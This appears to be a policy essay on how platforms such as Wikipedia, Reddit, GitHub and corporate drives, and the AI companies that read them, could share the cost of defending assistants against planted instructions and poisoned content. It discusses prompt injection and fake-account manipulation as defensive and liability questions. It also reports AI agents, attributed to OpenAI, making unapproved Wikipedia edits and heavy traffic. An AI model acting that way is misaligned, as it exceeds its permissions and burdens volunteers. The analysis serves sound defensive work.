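Platforms promise almost nothing to those who read from them for free. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text, even commercially, but disclaims any warranty. GitHub likewise offers its service "as is".

Wikimedia Enterprise is a paid service that bundles public data into a form that companies can reuse more easily, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026). *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* reports that Google has been a customer since 2022. Customers also get Wikimedia's signals about edit quality, but no guarantee that an article is right.

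Wikimedia offers some of this information free through public streams of edits and deletions, so a small developer can find out without paying for Enterprise that an editor has removed a page. Wikimedia also has models that estimate how likely editors are to revert an edit. The Wikimedia Foundation says in a recent research report that its researchers have released such a model for Wikidata, its database of structured facts, and tested it so that engineers could put it into service.

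Reddit licenses its content to Google, OpenAI and others. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they include warnings about manipulation. Reddit has said its partners must respect users' decisions to delete their posts and Reddit's own removals under its content policy. This makes the AI company responsible for deleting its copy, but it can't do so promptly unless it soon learns that the post is gone.

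When 404 Media asked about the WARP study, Reddit replied that it had fought spam and fake accounts for 20 years and would ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. In that reply, Reddit described how it protects its own site but promised nothing to the companies that read from it.

When a program fetches an issue or comment, GitHub includes the author's relationship to the project, such as whether they are a member or have contributed before. An agent could use this to ignore instructions planted by strangers. GitHub also publishes advisories that name malicious packages on npm, the JavaScript registry it owns, in a form that programs can check before installing anything. A new lookalike package won't be listed until somebody recognises it as malicious.

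Search engines set rules for the sites they list. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, and the Bing guidelines forbid site owners from planting instructions for Microsoft's models. A search engine can demote or remove pages that break its rules. But the rules place obligations on site owners and include no guarantees for AI companies that rely on the search results.

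On a corporate drive, the employer is the platform operator because it decides who may edit the files. It usually rents the storage, and often the assistant too, from a vendor such as Microsoft or Google. The AI company therefore makes the main contractual promises to the operator, the reverse of Reddit's position. The vendor keeps version histories and access logs and supplies defences against planted instructions, but the employer has to decide which outsiders may share files with its staff.

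### Who should bear the cost?

Legal scholars often argue that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, whom Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. This seems to point to the operator, which can remove a planted sentence once, while each AI company would have to catch it separately. If the operator's check costs C, and each of n AI companies would otherwise spend c on a check that works equally well, the operator's check is cheaper when

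C < n × c

Suppose 20 companies would each spend $10,000 a year. The operator's check then saves money as long as it costs less than $200,000.

The argument that platform operators owe something to AI systems is strongest for a forum that licenses its posts to AI companies. Reddit can see sign-in records and voting patterns that may expose a group of fake accounts, and an AI company can't get these from a comment's text. But a single well-written comment may look normal. Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can't forbid people to recommend a restaurant just because the comment might mislead a model.

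Which party can most easily guard against poisoning depends on the precaution as well as the source. The operator of a volunteer wiki can calculate a risk score for each edit with little effort, but checking whether a footnote supports a claim takes a person's time. A company can restrict editing on its own drive more easily than anyone else could, but only the assistant's vendor can change how the model treats what it reads.

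The operator also need not pay for the check it runs. If the check in the example costs $100,000, the 20 companies could split the bill at $5,000 each and still save half of what they would have spent.

Another view is that AI companies should pay because they choose the sources and profit from the answers. Zhang called poisoning "more their problem to solve" but didn't suggest there was an easy fix. Triedman told 404 Media that language models rely on the moderation that sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit already do. If so, AI companies benefit from checks by volunteers they don't pay.

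This argument is persuasive for Wikipedia, whose editors earn nothing from an assistant's answers. It is less persuasive for Reddit, which sells the comments that mislead its customers. With a corporate drive, the employer chose to connect its files to the assistant and also hopes to gain from it, so it is fair for the employer and the vendor to share the cost.

The argument also doesn't cover everyone who builds or runs an assistant. A student who runs the open-source Co-STORM, for example, may earn nothing from its answers. If AI companies had to pay for every false claim they repeated, they might also stop using forums and wikis, and their users would lose the first-hand advice found there.

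Some volunteers may object that they agreed to serve readers, not commercial products. Wikimedia CH's *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence* (2026), a report on a roundtable about Wikipedia's future, warns that companies could use shared resources like Wikipedia mainly to benefit AI development. Wikipedia's editors accepted a licence that allows commercial reuse, but they did not agree to keep the text safe for a particular company's product or to answer that company's questions within an hour.

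The same objection applies to Reddit's moderators, who are unpaid, but not to Reddit itself. The objection is weak for a corporate drive, where the employer pays the people who maintain the files. Even there, an employee who writes a rough note for two colleagues may not expect an assistant to quote it to the whole company.

However, Wikipedia's volunteers want to help many of the people who read an assistant's answers. An editor who removes a dangerous dose from an article protects those readers as well as visitors to the site. The objection is therefore stronger against extra work for AI companies than against ordinary corrections that also help those companies' users.

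New legal duties would be especially hard on a charity such as the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The Digital Services Act already requires Wikipedia to undergo audits and keep a register of risks, which includes disinformation and harassment, according to The Signpost (2024), the Wikipedia community's newspaper. Le Taurillon's *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act*, written from Wikimedia's point of view, argues that compliance probably takes a larger share of the Foundation's resources than of any other top-tier operator's. The article gives no figures, but Wikimedia depends on donations and volunteers, while most of the other operators are large companies.

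An AI company that pays for access has stronger grounds to expect something from the operator. An Enterprise customer can fairly expect a complete, prompt feed and the edit signals in its contract, but not that every article will be true, because the volunteers who write the articles get none of the money. Reddit sells the content itself, so customers can reasonably expect it to tell them when it removes a comment for manipulation. On a corporate drive, the employer is the paying customer and can expect the vendor to fix a flaw in the assistant.

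But giving safety warnings only to paying customers would be a mistake, because a warning about a poisoned medical article protects patients whichever assistant they use. Payment could also change an operator's priorities. *Mining the commons* acknowledges that Wikimedia's deals can look like a sensible way to recover costs, but compares them to enclosure, the fencing-off of shared land for private gain. If paying customers could demand particular editorial decisions, the community that writes Wikipedia would lose some control over it.

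A sensible division would have the operator share what it knows about an edit and the AI company decide whether to use it. Suppose the operator estimates the probability r that an edit is bad. Let H be the harm if an assistant repeats a bad edit and D the cost of holding back a good one. The assistant should hold the edit back when

r × H > (1 − r) × D, which is the same as r > D / (H + D)

For a medical assistant, a bad edit might be 99 times as harmful as a delay, so it should hold back any edit with a risk above 1 percent. For a quiz game, the two might be equally harmful, and the threshold would be 50 percent. The operator can't choose one threshold that suits both. The AI company knows how people use its product, but without the operator's data it has less evidence for estimating r.

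### What AI companies owe the platforms

AI companies can also harm the sources they read. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits and heavy traffic by agents that it attributed to OpenAI (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). The Foundation found no evidence that its data had been compromised, but said the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

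Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. OpenAI later told a Russian state news agency that its investigation had not so far established any effect on Wikimedia's service in May, according to RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026).

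Wikipedia allows automated editing, but a bot's operator has to disclose the bot and get the community's approval. An AI company that lets its agents edit without approval makes more work for Wikipedia's volunteers. If the edits are false and reach ordinary articles, other assistants may repeat them. The company is then a source of planted text as well as a possible victim of it.

Wikimedia wants website owners to be able to identify AI systems easily and choose how those systems interact with their sites. That seems a modest request, since a site can't apply its rules to an agent it doesn't recognise. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that members of both parties at a US Senate hearing had recently raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause.

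Even agents and crawlers that only read can be expensive to serve. *Mining the commons* notes that bandwidth for downloading Wikimedia's images and other media had risen 50 percent since January 2024, and that scraper bots accounted for 65 percent of the most resource-intensive traffic. Companies can reduce this load by using bulk downloads or a paid feed and by not refetching unchanged pages.

AI companies could also report planted text when they find it, instead of only excluding it from their own results. An assistant that compares hundreds of pages may notice the same suspicious sentence on several forums, while each forum's moderators see only one copy. A person or a careful filter should check the reports before they are sent, because thousands of false alarms would create more work for volunteer moderators.

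### What an operator could reasonably supply

Most items in the following table use information that operators already have. They don't require the operator to guarantee that its text is true.

| What the operator could supply | What exists already |
|---|---|
| The history of each text, with authors and times | Done on Wikipedia, for files on GitHub and on most corporate drives; Reddit marks edited comments but does not publish earlier versions |
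| Prompt notice of edits and removals | Done by Wikimedia, which has free public streams; Reddit requires partners to respect removals, but its contracts are not public |
| A risk score for each recent edit | Partly done by Wikimedia, which has models for Wikipedia and has been preparing one for Wikidata |
| The author's standing | Partly done: GitHub supplies the author's relationship to the project, and Reddit shows an account's age |
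| A list of known malicious items | Done for many software packages; there seems to be no comparable list of false claims planted on wikis or forums |
| A warning when a topic is under attack | Mostly not done in a form that programs can use, although Wikipedia marks protected pages |
| Snapshots that leave time for review | Not part of Wikimedia's published plan for its new exports |
| A signature on each revision | Not done on Wikipedia; optional for changes to code on GitHub |
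| A way for AI companies to report planted text | Partly done: EU law requires a channel for reporting illegal content, but false text is often legal |
| Labels for files that outsiders can edit | Partly done on corporate drives, which record sharing permissions but don't always pass them to the assistant as a warning |
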